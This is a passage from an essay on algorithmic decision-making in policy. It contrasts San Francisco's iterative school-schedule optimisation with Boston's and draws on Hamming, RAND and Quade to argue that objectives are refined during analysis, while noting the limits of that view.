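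San Francisco's schools asked Delarue for help in December 2020, and he and his colleagues described the project in *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. This time they produced many schedules with similar bus costs. School staff compared them and asked for changes before the district adopted one in 2021, so they could object to a particular school's time while it was still easy to alter. This seems a better use of the program, although San Francisco's success and Boston's failure don't show that the method made the difference. Boston's plan also affected far more schools at once than most districts would attempt to change.

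### Revising the objective

The San Francisco method resembles one that engineers had recommended for decades. Hamming, drawing on the engineer Westerman, taught that a client usually knows the symptoms of a problem but may not know its cause. The engineer offers a solution, and by examining it they both learn what the client really wanted, so the next solution has a different objective. On this view there is no final solution, and a solution that leaves nobody understanding the problem better has largely failed.

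Military analysts had reached a similar view. *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* (1958), a RAND paper, describes the Air Force's objectives for the B-36 bomber as numerous, rapidly changing and partly in conflict. It recommends that a study start and end with the Air Force's objectives but refine them along the way. Quade went further and thought that initially vague objectives could be an advantage. An official who asks where to build a medical centre may really want a healthier district, and several neighbourhood clinics might do more for it, but an analyst with precise instructions to find a site would never consider the clinics.

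This weakens the sceptical argument without refuting it. People often form their weights while looking at the options, whereas the sceptic assumes the weights are settled before the analysis begins. An official who has demanded a limit on casualties may relax it on learning that the last life saved costs $100 million. Two officials who disagree in the abstract may also find they prefer the same plan. Quade accepted Arrow's theorem but thought analysts could still help conflicting parties reach an accommodation by showing them the consequences of their aims.

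But revision doesn't always improve an objective. An official may drop an aim because he has learned that it matters less than he thought, or because he is tired of hearing how much it costs, and an analyst may be unable to tell which. Revision also gives more influence to the people who take part in it. If a school's staff review ten draft schedules and its parents see only the last, the final schedule will probably reflect the staff's wishes more than the parents'.

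Revision also requires reversible decisions. Rittel and Webber pointed out that a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. A school can return to its old hours after a year, although some parents will have changed jobs to fit the new ones.
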